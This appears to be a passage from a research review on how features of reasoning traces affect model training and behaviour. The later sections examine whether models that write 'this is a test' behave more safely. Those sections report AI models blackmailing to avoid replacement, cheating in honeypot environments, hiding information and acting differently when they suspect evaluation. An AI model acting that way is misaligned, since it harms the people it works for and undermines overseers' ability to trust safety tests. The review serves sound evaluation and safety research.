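The three-line traces contained no checking or backtracking, which Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) had identified as crucial in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. They studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before this training, Qwen checked its work and backtracked much more often than Llama, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

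The researchers therefore primed Llama with traces in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet backtracked, alone or in combination with checking, setting subgoals or working backwards from the target. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. When it was primed instead with equally long traces made of placeholder tokens, Llama stayed at 30–35%, so length alone does not explain the improvement. Traces with the same behaviours but wrong answers worked as well as the original set, which shows that the answers did not need to be correct.

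Neither arm isolates backtracking, because the placeholder tokens also lack arithmetic and no arm used traces in which Claude worked straight towards an answer. A further experiment came closer by using another model to rewrite mathematical web documents into a common format. This produced two sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in the four behaviours and one with very little of them. Only the rich set brought Llama up to Qwen's level. This rules out the format and the amount of text as explanations, although documents that naturally contain checks and backtracking may also differ in topic or quality.

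Gandhi and colleagues' results can be consistent with those of Misra and colleagues if the value of backtracking depends on the task. A model can solve most GSM8K problems in a straight line, whereas Countdown usually requires trying several combinations. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, tested this more directly. They used search programs to write priming traces with a set number of dead ends, and then applied reinforcement learning. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B was:

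| Task | No backtracks | One | Two (Sudoku: five) | Three (Sudoku: ten) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D (grid patterns) | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Countdown | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Sudoku | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |

In two other models, no backtracks again worked best for Arc-1D and one backtrack worked best for Countdown. The Sudoku results were less stable. Qwen2.5-3B scored 14.4%, 0.0%, 28.9% and 0.0% as the number of backtracks rose, so some training runs had probably failed. More backtracks also make a trace longer. A comparison with traces of equal length but no dead ends would show whether each task has a best amount of backtracking or only a best trace length.

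### Content and order of the steps

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tried to separate the structure of a trace from its content. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct mathematics traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and on altered versions of them, without reinforcement learning. The wrong-answer arm used the same number of other traces. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks:

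| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All keywords such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little impact. The keyword-removal results are good evidence that a model can learn most of this skill without seeing the keywords. As with bans on "wait", though, removing the keywords may have left the checks themselves in place. Removing a fifth of the keywords lowered the score slightly more than removing all of them, so differences of a few points may be noise.

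The model trained on shuffled steps wrote longer traces with more keywords than the one trained on unaltered traces, but performed no better than the original model. More than 92% of its responses began with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. Learning to write such words is therefore not enough to improve performance.

Structure and content are harder to separate than the conclusion implies. Shuffling separates a step from the results it uses, so it damages the meaning as well as the order. Content also matters at the extreme, since randomising every digit destroyed the model's ability to answer.

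*Shape of Thought* (2025) found that training a weaker model on a stronger model's wrong-answer traces sometimes improved it more than training on correct solutions written by people. The paper attributes this to the machine-written text being closer to what the weaker model would itself write. Familiarity with the text can therefore confound comparisons between traces from different sources. Li and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong answers largely avoids this problem because QwQ wrote both sets.

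### Traces that belong to another problem

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has tested whether training traces need to have anything to do with the problem. The group's latest work, with other institutions, is by Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. They trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on synthetic word problems, for which a program can check every step. One arm received each problem with a trace from a different problem. In another, the first 30% of the trace's sentences became a jumble of their own tokens. All the models trained on problems with up to 15 operations:

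| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 30% jumbled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| From another problem | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%. The model that learned to answer without a trace scored higher than 81.7%, so that figure isn't evidence that irrelevant traces help. The jumbled traces helped, even though none of the traces the model wrote were valid. A trace can therefore be useful without being a readable derivation, but here it had to contain information about the problem.

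This limits a well-known earlier result from the same group. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters to find paths through mazes. On mazes of the type used in training, accuracy was 10.0% with solutions alone, 79.9% with correct search traces and 83.3% with irrelevant traces taken from other mazes. When the group trained on a different type of maze, irrelevant traces beat correct ones by an even wider margin, and a second random starting point gave the same pattern. The comparison with correct traces shows that a trace need not describe the right maze to help. But the models trained on solutions alone also had much less text about mazes to learn from, which could explain part of their low score.

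Irrelevant traces lost their advantage over solutions alone when Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a larger model already trained on ordinary text. On the type of maze used in training, the model scored 99.7% after fine-tuning on solutions alone and 98.0% after fine-tuning on irrelevant traces. On a harder type, the scores were 78.2% and 76.6%, compared with 99.3% for correct traces. Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with their main ones, since irrelevant traces still beat the model before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on solutions alone is the better comparison, however, because it shows whether adding irrelevant traces helps.

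### Reflection that improves the first answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that an effect in training can differ from an effect within a trace. They took correct traces in which the model reached the right answer more than six times, and made six training sets by cutting the traces after the first candidate answer, after the second, and so on up to the sixth. The sets therefore differed in how much reflection they contained, which the researchers define as everything after the first candidate answer. Each set had 28 million tokens, and the set with the most reflection covered half as many questions as the set with the least, so neither more text nor more questions could explain any advantage from more reflection.

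Training on the set with the most reflection led to 4.05 points higher accuracy than training on the set with the least, averaged over two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Of this gain, 3.75 points were already present in the models' first candidate answers, and later reflection added only 0.3. Text cannot affect an answer that comes before it, so the reflection in the training data must have helped mainly by changing the weights. Kang and colleagues suggest that it exposed the models to more ways of solving each problem. However, their definition of reflection excludes any "Wait" before the first candidate answer, so better checking at that stage could also have contributed.

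Another experiment varied the share of training traces in which reflection corrected a wrong answer. Raising that share from 0% to 100% changed Llama's accuracy from 26.9% to 26.6%. The model also became almost no better at correcting itself. After a wrong candidate answer, the chance that its next one was right went from 5.0% to 5.3%.

Reflection can still help within a trace. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after its first candidate answer, its average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, although some of this loss may come from stopping at the wrong place.

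The pattern does not hold in every study. *Diagnosing Harmful Continuation in Answer-Correct Long-CoT Training Traces* (2026) found that once a trace has supported its answer, some of the text that follows makes the trace worse for training. In *Learning from Your Own Mistakes* (2026), training on corrected errors improved both direct solutions and the success rate of corrections. In *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), which studied models that answer questions about video, reinforcement learning made reflection more useful but left first answers no more accurate, the opposite of Kang and colleagues' result.

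The video study also explains why this can happen. Let a be the accuracy of the first answer, ρ the chance that reflection fixes a wrong answer and δ the chance that it spoils a right one. Final accuracy is then

a(1 − δ) + (1 − a)ρ = ρ + a(1 − ρ − δ).

If ρ is 0.4 and δ is 0.1, raising first-answer accuracy by one point raises final accuracy by only half a point. The better the model is at fixing errors, the less a reward for the final answer trains it to get the first answer right.

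A pattern that helps a model learn may therefore not help in a given answer. An increase in a pattern during training does not show that the pattern is useful, either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that models trained for reasoning correct themselves more and express more uncertainty, but that these are not the behaviours most associated with right answers. Training can also remove a pattern from the text while leaving the underlying behaviour in place.

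### Connecting training effects to trace effects

Researchers can attribute a training effect to a pattern only if the training sets otherwise match as closely as possible, with the same problems, source of traces and length. Matching length can conflict with matching the number of questions, as in Kang and colleagues' experiment, where longer traces left room for fewer questions. Researchers could address this by running one comparison with equal numbers of tokens and another with equal numbers of questions. Repeating the training runs would show how much of a difference is due to chance, which is a particular concern when results are as erratic as those for Sudoku.

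Even a perfectly matched comparison would not show whether the pattern itself helps when it appears in a trace. Researchers could test this by resampling from the trained model. Suppose a model trained on traces with checks scores 60%, and one trained on matched traces without checks scores 50%. The researchers take typical prefixes from the first model's traces and compare continuations that begin with a check to continuations that don't. If 61% of the continuations that begin with a check end in right answers, compared with 60% of the others, checks at those points explain very little of the 10-point gain. If the figures are 61% and 50%, checks could explain much of the gain, provided that the model writes them often.

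Comparing a model's answers before and after a check in finished traces is a weaker test. In *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), a trained audio model reconsidered its answer after phrases such as "Let me listen again". Out of 1,132 responses, it corrected 99 wrong answers and changed 56 right answers to wrong ones. This is a net improvement, but without continuations that lacked the phrase, we can't tell whether the model would have corrected itself anyway.

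Counting a pattern before and after training can also miss what changed. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), reinforcement learning left the average number of backtracks per trace almost the same, at 23.9 compared with 24.2, but shifted them towards problems the model solved.

The resampling has to come after the training because training can change how much an answer depends on its trace. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured this dependence with a score during reinforcement learning. Without priming, the score fell from about 0.1 to 0.05. After priming with 64 or 512 expert traces, it reached about 0.4. A sentence that had no effect on the original model's answer may therefore affect the trained model's answer.

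## Does writing "this is a test" make a model behave more safely?

Researchers have applied most of these methods to the claim that a model behaves more safely when it writes in its trace that it may be in a test. Such a statement is called verbalised evaluation awareness. If the claim is true, safety tests make models look safer than they are in ordinary use. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether the statement has any effect, partly because they tested different things.

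### The gap in Anthropic's blackmail test

Anthropic sampled Claude Opus 4 500 times in the version of its blackmail scenario that told the model to first consider whether it was in an evaluation. The model concluded that it was in an evaluation in 64.8% of runs and that the situation was real in 21.4%, and gave no verdict in the rest. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was in an evaluation (about 21 of 324) and in 55.1% of those where it concluded the situation was real (about 59 of 107), a gap too large to be explained by chance.

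The prompt can't explain the correlation either, because every run used the same one, but earlier text in the trace could. The model might remark that the emails make blackmail suspiciously easy, and that remark could both lead it to conclude that it is being evaluated and make it less likely to choose blackmail. A model already leaning towards blackmail might also be more inclined to treat the threat as genuine. One could test these explanations by cutting each trace just before the model states whether the scenario is a test, then having it continue from each possible verdict, but Anthropic reports no such experiment. The company cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what it "truly believes".

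Comparing runs with and without the notice provides some causal evidence. Without it, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 86% of runs when it faced only the threat of replacement, and in 96% when its goals also conflicted with the company's. With the notice, the overall rate can't have exceeded 30%, even if the model blackmailed in every run where it reached no verdict on whether the situation was real. If the prompts were otherwise the same, adding the notice prevented most of the blackmail. But the notice both raises the possibility of a test and makes the model deliberate before acting, and either could have reduced the blackmail. Even when the model concluded that the situation was real, it blackmailed less often (55.1%) than it did without the notice, which suggests that the verdict doesn't fully explain the reduction.

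Models seldom mention testing unprompted in such scenarios. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* surveyed open-weight models and found that most made almost no statements about it. Removing the system prompt's instructions to reflect eliminated awareness even in capable models. Anthropic's figures therefore come from a model that had been told to consider whether it was being tested.

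### Refusing harmful requests

*Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom), published in May 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, was a joint study with the UK's AI Security Institute. It covered about 19 benchmarks, many of them collections of harmful requests. According to *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, which reused the study's method, models wrote that they might be in a test in about 3–6% of rollouts, and refused harmful requests 3–18 percentage points more often in those rollouts. Even if the statements caused the whole difference, they could raise an overall refusal rate by about 1 point at most.

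Some of the difference comes from the prompts, because a request that looks like a test is often one that the model would refuse anyway. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, sampled Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 52 prompts from FORTRESS, a set of harmful requests about national security and public safety. The model refused in 63.3% of rollouts with a test statement and 36.3% of those without one, a gap of 27 points. Giving every prompt equal weight reduces the gap to about 21 points. The Olmo study compared rollouts of the same FORTRESS question at successive stages of training. The difference in refusal varied widely between checkpoints, with a noisy upward trend during reinforcement learning.

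Earlier text in the trace may confound this comparison less than it does others. In *Logits as a new monitor for evaluation awareness*, Aranguri calculated the probability that a model would write "The user might be testing" at each sentence boundary of a trace. On FORTRESS, this probability was nearly the same in rollouts that contained a test statement and in rollouts of the same prompt that did not. Whether the rollout contained a statement explained 0.4% of the variation in this probability, while whether the prompt ever produced one explained 24.9%. This suggests that, for a given prompt, whether a statement appears depends largely on random sampling. If so, comparing rollouts of the same prompt comes fairly close to a randomised experiment. But Aranguri measured the probability of only one phrase, and only 13.3% of the statements in the data began with it, so other kinds of test statement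 could still depend on earlier text.

Aranguri and Bloom also intervened on the traces of one model, Kimi K2.5, on FORTRESS. They sampled continuations from just before and just after a test statement, and refusal was more likely in those sampled after it. Because both sets of continuations follow the same earlier text, this is good evidence that writing the statement makes this model more likely to refuse these requests. It doesn't show whether the effect depends on the exact words or only on the idea.

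Earlier edits to reasoning traces by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research suggest the same effect. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn describes experiments on covert behaviour, such as withholding information from the user. Removing reasoning about tests from the traces made covert behaviour more common, and inserting such reasoning made it less common. He also describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then wrote less about being tested and misbehaved more. This is weaker evidence that the written statements affect behaviour, because the suppressed features may affect it directly.

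### Eight models and four benchmarks

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) tested the claim much more broadly and found very little effect. They used eight open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-32B, and four benchmarks of 500 items each. The first measured how harmful the model's answers were, from 0 to 4. The second had the model choose between aligned and misaligned actions in situations where misalignment would be useful to it. The third measured whether the model gave utilitarian or duty-based answers to moral dilemmas, and the fourth measured whether its answers to political statements were left-leaning, right-leaning or noncommittal.

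They compared rollouts with and without test statements in three ways, always within the same prompt:

- In the observational comparison, each model answered every prompt ten times. The researchers split the rollouts by whether a test statement appeared and took the majority answer in each group.
- For insertion, they took traces without a test statement and added one, either at the very start or about a third of the way through. The model then wrote the rest. As a control edit, they inserted a sentence in which the model reflects on its own thinking without mentioning evaluation.
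- For removal, they cut traces just before the first test statement and resampled until the model finished its reasoning without one, up to 20 times. The control continuations started just after the statement, so they kept it.

Many of the studies described earlier had no such control edits.

They measured effects with Cohen's ω, which compares two distributions of answers. With two possible answers, a share p in the control group and a difference Δ between the groups,

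ω = |Δ| / √( p(1 − p) ).

By convention, an ω of 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 is a medium one. If p is 50%, an ω of 0.06 corresponds to a difference of 3 percentage points.

Inserting a test statement a third of the way through the trace had an ω of at most 0.06 on every benchmark, and removing naturally occurring ones had an ω of at most 0.12. In the observational comparison, behaviour shifted by at most 3.7 points, mainly on the safety benchmark. Choices on the alignment benchmark hardly changed in any condition.

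On the political benchmark, the inserted sentence moved answers towards noncommittal ones by 11.3 points (ω = 0.27) when it was placed at the very start of the trace, but had almost no effect (ω = 0.01) when it was placed a third of the way through. Knecht and colleagues infer that models commit to an answer early and mention testing afterwards, so the statement reflects the answer rather than causing it.

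The results show that the statement can cause a shift at the start of the trace, at least for political opinions, but no longer does so once the model has written a third of its reasoning. This is compatible with the model committing to an answer early, but it is weak evidence that test statements reflect the answer. If they did, answers should differ noticeably between rollouts with and without a spontaneous statement, but on most of the benchmarks they hardly differed.

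Models often wrote the idea of a test again after the researchers cut it, and many traces reached the limit of 20 attempts. The traces that the researchers cleared may therefore be the ones in which the idea was weakest. Keeping only continuations that never mention a test also selects them by something that happens after the removal, as in Macar and colleagues' experiment on blackmail. Either problem could bias the estimate, and the direction is hard to tell. The insertion experiment has neither problem, but it used the same few generic sentences for every benchmark, and Macar and colleagues found that models often ignored handwritten sentences of that kind.

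### Tests of ability and tests of limits

A model can suspect different kinds of test. Zhuang and Aranguri separated statements about ability ("they might be testing if I can follow strict formatting") from statements about limits ("the user is testing my boundaries"). On 55 FORTRESS prompts, chosen because they produced the most test statements, Qwen3-32B refused this often:

| What the trace contained | Rollouts | Refused |
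|---|---|---|
| No test statement | 17,889 | 34.7% |
| Test of ability | 2,863 | 42.6% |
| Test of limits | 3,008 | 79.8% |
| Both | 1,982 | 54.1% |
| Test of an unspecified kind | 1,103 | 77.2% |

Among rollouts of the same prompt, a 32-point gap remained between test statements about ability and those about limits. A study that pools all test statements would report an average that describes neither kind.

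To find out whether the statements caused the difference, the researchers took one trace without a test statement for each of 52 prompts, cut it at a random sentence boundary and inserted a sentence beginning "Wait, the user might be testing". They then sampled 50 continuations. These are some of the endings they tried:

| Ending of the inserted sentence | Refused |
|---|---|
| "my ability to follow complex instructions" | 48.8% |
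| "if I follow their instructions" | 53.0% |
| "me for capabilities" | 55.9% |
| "me" | 58.7% |
| "my boundaries" | 60.4% |
| "if I can generate such content" | 61.6% |
| "me for safety" | 61.7% |
| "if I'll generate harmful content" | 68.5% |
| "my ability to refuse" | 70.7% |

The endings are the only difference between the conditions, so they must have caused the differences in refusal. Zhuang and Aranguri emphasise the 21.9-point gap between the first and last rows. But a sentence about the ability to refuse also suggests refusing, and one about complex instructions suggests following them, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The fairest comparison is between "me for capabilities" and "me for safety", which differ in one word. That gap is 5.8 points, much smaller than the 32 points between spontaneous statements. The experiment therefore supports the view that the content of the suspicion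 matters, but suggests that most of the correlation has another source. Olmo 3 showed the same broad pattern.

The two kinds of statement have opposite effects only when compared with the generic "testing me". Every inserted sentence led to more refusals than the 42.3% in the original traces. The comparison with the original traces is less reliable, because there were only 52 original answers and no neutral sentence was inserted as a control. Each inserted sentence also begins with "Wait", which might make the model reconsider a harmful request regardless of what follows.

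The researchers also tried the before-and-after method that had worked for Kimi K2.5. They cut Qwen3-32B's traces just before and just after spontaneous test statements. In 66% of the continuations from before the statement, the model wrote a test statement of the same kind again, usually within a few sentences. Zhuang and Aranguri draw no causal conclusion, because comparing only the continuations that stayed silent would mean comparing different sorts of trace. But their counts also allow a comparison that keeps every continuation, which avoids that selection:

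| Kind of statement | Refused when continuing from just before it | Refused when continuing from just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Test of ability | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| Test of limits | 73.5% | 74.6% |

Keeping the statement changed refusal by about 1 point or less. The difference of almost 28 points between the two kinds of statement existed before the model wrote either of them. Some of it may come from the prompts, which are unevenly split between the two groups, and the rest may come from earlier text in the traces.

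As in Du and colleagues' analysis, the model often writes the idea again after the statement is removed, which partly hides the statement's effect. For tests of limits, 31% of continuations did not repeat the idea. If the rest behave as though the original sentence had stayed, the effect is about 1.1 / 0.31, or 3.5 points, which is still small. For spontaneous statements in Qwen3-32B, the symptom reading fits best, meaning that something in the prompt and the earlier trace makes both the statement and the refusal likely.

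This is compatible with the insertion results because an inserted sentence adds an idea that was absent from the trace, whereas a spontaneous one usually appears where the model was likely to express the idea anyway.

### Behaviour that persists without the words

If test statements are only symptoms, removing them should leave behaviour unchanged. Montoya, Haskins and Adams tested this in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular trait. These models had learned to add type hints (optional labels for the kind of data a program handles) more often when a coding task looked like an evaluation than when it looked like real use.

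The researchers resampled the traces until no detectable test statement remained. In evaluations, a version of Nemotron still used type hints more often, by 7.0 percentage points, and a smaller Qwen3.5 model by 65.3 points. A model can therefore respond to signs of a test without writing that it has noticed them. Training had linked the signs directly to the behaviour here, so these results don't show how often this happens in models without such training. Feng and colleagues at the University of Tokyo altered a model's neurons and likewise estimated that the loss of such statements accounted for little of the resulting change in refusal.

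In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared an internal signal in six open models with what the models wrote about testing. In every model, a probe on at least one layer distinguished evaluation prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. But across prompts, the correlation between the probe's score and how much the model wrote about testing was below 0.19.

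That figure may slightly understate how closely the two are related. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of awareness, and when about 5% of outputs do, even a probe that ranked them perfectly would reach a rank correlation of only about 0.38. The signal was still weak, since a random direction did at least as well in four of the six models. Pushing the internal state towards the evaluation side of the probe made models write about testing more often, so the direction can influence these statements even though it hardly predicts when they occur naturally.

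As with statements about self-preservation, finding no effect from writing "this is a test" doesn't rule out a large effect from what the model has detected but not written down.

### Telling the model in the prompt

Researchers can tell the model in the prompt that it is in a test, instead of editing its trace. This measures the total effect of that information on the model's behaviour, including effects that don't depend on what it writes in the trace.

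In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in evaluations and in comparable real use. All six models handled these situations worse in evaluations, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when tested. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose.

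Telling the agent that it was being evaluated had no significant effect. Naming the correct objective of the evaluation raised success substantially, and naming an incorrect one lowered it. As with Zhuang and Aranguri's inserted sentences, what the model thinks the test measures matters more than whether it thinks it is being tested. But naming the right objective also tells the agent what to pay attention to. A control prompt that gave the same objective as an ordinary instruction, without mentioning an evaluation, would show whether presenting it as a test has any additional effect.

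peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in one recent model. The test was a honeypot, an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Adding the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reduced cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% of runs. The same line reduced cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and it covers one environment. The line also mentions that the benchmark measures behaviour, which hints at the objective. Still, the contrast between the two models suggests that a null result for one generation may not hold for the next.

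To complement Knecht and colleagues' experiments, Jonnalagadda (2026) varied the prompt across 32,170 rollouts. The draft report found that how the prompt framed the situation predicted changes in refusal more reliably than statements in the trace about being tested. This would make sense if models respond to signs of a test as they read the prompt and only sometimes mention them in the trace.

These results can't show that writing "this is a test" makes a model behave more safely, because the prompt can also influence behaviour directly. Swapping traces between the two versions of the prompt, as in the experiments on hints, would help separate the effect of the trace from the direct effect of the prompt.

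### Why the studies disagree

Aranguri and Bloom found an effect in Kimi K2.5, while Knecht and colleagues found almost none in the same model on their safety benchmark. Differences between models therefore can't fully explain the conflicting results, and differences between the benchmarks probably explain much of the conflict. Knecht and colleagues acknowledge that models seldom behaved unsafely on their safety and alignment benchmarks, so a test statement had little unsafe behaviour to reduce. FORTRESS requests, by contrast, are written like jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules), and models often comply with them.

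If a statement raises the log-odds of refusing by 0.5, a model that refuses 42% of requests on one benchmark would then refuse 54%, a rise of 12 points with an ω of 0.25. On a benchmark where the model already refuses 97%, the rate would rise to about 98%, with an ω of 0.07. The same influence would look like a clear effect on the first benchmark and almost no effect on the second.

This can't account for the small effects on the moral and political benchmarks, where answers had more room to change. Pooling results across models may hide effects there. On the political benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B's answers moved 26.1 points to the left, while other models that shifted became noncommittal. If the other seven models had not moved at all, the pooled shift to the left would be only 3.3 points, and movement in other directions would reduce it further. But most individual models shifted only slightly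 on most benchmarks, so cancellation explains only part of the null result. It is also unclear which answers to the moral and political questions would count as safer.

The models differ in other ways. Most of the effect that Knecht and colleagues found on their safety benchmark came from Qwen3-32B, which is also the model in which Zhuang and Aranguri's insertions raised or lowered refusal. The before-and-after method showed that the statement had an effect in Kimi K2.5 but hardly any in Qwen3-32B when every continuation was counted. Part of this difference may arise because Qwen3-32B readily writes a deleted idea again.

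The position of the sentence also matters, at least for political answers. Jia and Mu's planted errors did more damage early in a trace, and a test statement may work similarly. But Zhuang and Aranguri inserted their sentences at random points and still saw differences in refusal, so a late statement can still have an effect. Their sentences mostly came from phrases that Qwen3-32B often writes, and some closely matched the request, whereas Knecht and colleagues used the same few sentences for harmful requests, moral dilemmas and political opinions.

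A model that writes "this is a test" may mean different kinds of test, such as a test of its ability or of its limits. When Zhuang and Aranguri steered Qwen3-32B's internal state towards evaluation awareness, the share of test statements that were only about ability rose from 28.9% to 57.0%, and the share only about limits fell from 43.9% to 19.4%. An intervention that changes how often a model mentions testing can therefore also change which kind of test it mentions, and one change may raise the refusal rate while the other lowers it.

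The evidence that the exact words matter is weak, because changing a few of them usually shifted refusal rates by only a few points unless the new words also hinted at what to do. There is better evidence that the idea of a particular thing being tested makes a model behave more safely, both from inserted sentences and from OpenAI's prompts. Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS is the clearest case of a bare statement of being in a test having this effect, and most of the other text edits had little effect. Many spontaneous statements seem to be effects of what the model has already read and written.

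The question remains open for the blackmail result, because none of these studies cut Claude Opus 4's traces at the verdict, and its successors may respond differently. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a more recent model, reports that awareness of a test shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts. That figure comes from a judge model's assessment of internal readouts and was not checked with an intervention. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the card does little to estimate how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

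## What a causal claim about a trace feature should report

Researchers often say that a feature "drives" behaviour, whether they compared finished traces or resampled from a fixed prefix. For each design, the table gives a narrower claim and the main question the design leaves unanswered.

| Design | Strongest sentence it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing traces across prompts | "The phrase predicts the behaviour across these prompts." | Differences between prompts |
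| Comparing rollouts of the same prompt | "On the same prompt, rollouts with the phrase show the behaviour more often." | Earlier text in the trace |
| Banning or inserting a word | "Blocking (or adding) this word changes this model's score." | Whether the model expresses the idea in other words |
| Hand edit with a control edit | "Changing this content here changes the answer, beyond the effect of editing as such." | Whether the model's own text would do the same |
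| Resampling | "Writing this kind of sentence changes the answer at this point in these traces." | Which feature of the sentence matters, and what happens in other traces |
| Replaying a rollout with its original random noise | "In this rollout, the phrase changed the outcome." | Other rollouts, and how the sampler turns noise into tokens |
| Changing activations | "Changing this internal direction changes the behaviour." | What the direction represents |
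| Swapping traces between prompts, in both directions | "The words, not an internal state, carry the effect." | Which words |
| Training on matched data with and without the pattern | "Training on this pattern changes the behaviour." | Whether the pattern helps when it appears in a trace |

Pearl arranged causal questions on a ladder, with association at the bottom, intervention above it and counterfactuals at the top. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the ladder to research on networks' internals. If changing a model's activations changes how often it refuses, a researcher can claim that this intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions. The result does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the intervention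 will work on new jailbreaks. A claim about a single run, such as "This sentence made the model blackmail in this run", is counterfactual, and ordinary resampling does not support it.

Yan and colleagues applied causal discovery to labelled text patterns, a method that falls between the comparisons and the interventions. They also prompted the model to show selected patterns and found a significant effect (p = 0.013). This is interventional evidence, but the prompt can change more than those patterns.

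A claim that the trace's words carry an effect needs two results. The behaviour must change when the trace is swapped under a fixed prompt, and stay the same when the prompt changes under a fixed trace. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) comes close to showing both. It gave agents a history in which one log file started either locked or unlocked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when using its own reasoning, but it did so in 43 of 114 pairs when given reasoning written for the unlocked version. With the reasoning fixed, changing the history affected the move in at most two pairs.

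Editing only the statements about the lock changed the move in just one pair, so the effect seems to come from the trace's conclusions and plan, not from the sentences a reader would probably have singled out. The network still computes an internal state from the swapped words, so the experiment is evidence only against a state that carries information from the original prompt and bypasses the trace.

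### When the label creates the effect

Every design in the table depends on labels for the feature and the behaviour, and randomisation can't correct labelling errors. Jia and Mu had a language model judge whether Gemma had ignored a planted error or corrected it. They ran the judge with four sets of instructions on the 15,336 continuations that had not followed the error, and the share labelled "ignored the error" ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

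The hard cases are those where the model silently returns to the original number. Under its original instructions, the judge counted this as a correction, while two human annotators counted it as ignoring the error. In a sample of 500 continuations, the annotators agreed with each other on 97.4%, but their final labels matched the judge's original labels on only 76.0%.

Jia and Mu's main finding, about how often the model follows an error, does not depend on this distinction. The four sets of instructions could not have changed it, because the judge was given only continuations that had not followed the error. The human check is better evidence for the finding. On the simpler question of whether the model followed the error, the annotators always agreed with each other and agreed with the original label 96.2% of the time.

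An earlier labelling rule in the same study produced a false result. It counted a continuation as a correction if it contained words such as "wait" or "actually", but some of the researchers' own planted text contained those words. The label therefore partly recorded which edit the researchers had made. A probe that predicted this label from the model's internal states scored 99.9%. With the judge's labels, a probe using the same internal states scored 75.0%, compared with about 67% for always guessing the most common outcome.

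Reasonable definitions can also disagree. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 traces in which a hint had changed the model's answer. The share of traces classified as acknowledging the hint was 74.4% with a keyword search, 82.6% with the same search plus a panel of language models, and 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4. Among traces with hints that appeal to the user's opinion, there were 883 in which the panel method found an acknowledgement and Claude did not, and 2 in which the reverse happened. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models by the panel method and seventh by Claude's labels.

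Young attributes the gap to the classifiers' different definitions. The keyword search looked for a mention of the hint, whereas Claude had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer. He recommends reporting a range across several classifiers. The stricter definition is also a problem for a causal study, because the judge has to answer part of the causal question to assign the label. A label such as "mentions the professor's opinion" leaves that question to the experiment.

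### What the judge should see

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that rewriting an agent's reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged can change a judge's verdict on whether the agent succeeded. A judge that labels behaviour should therefore not see the trace. Whoever labels the trace should also not see the answer, because knowing that the model refused may lead them to find more doubt in the trace.

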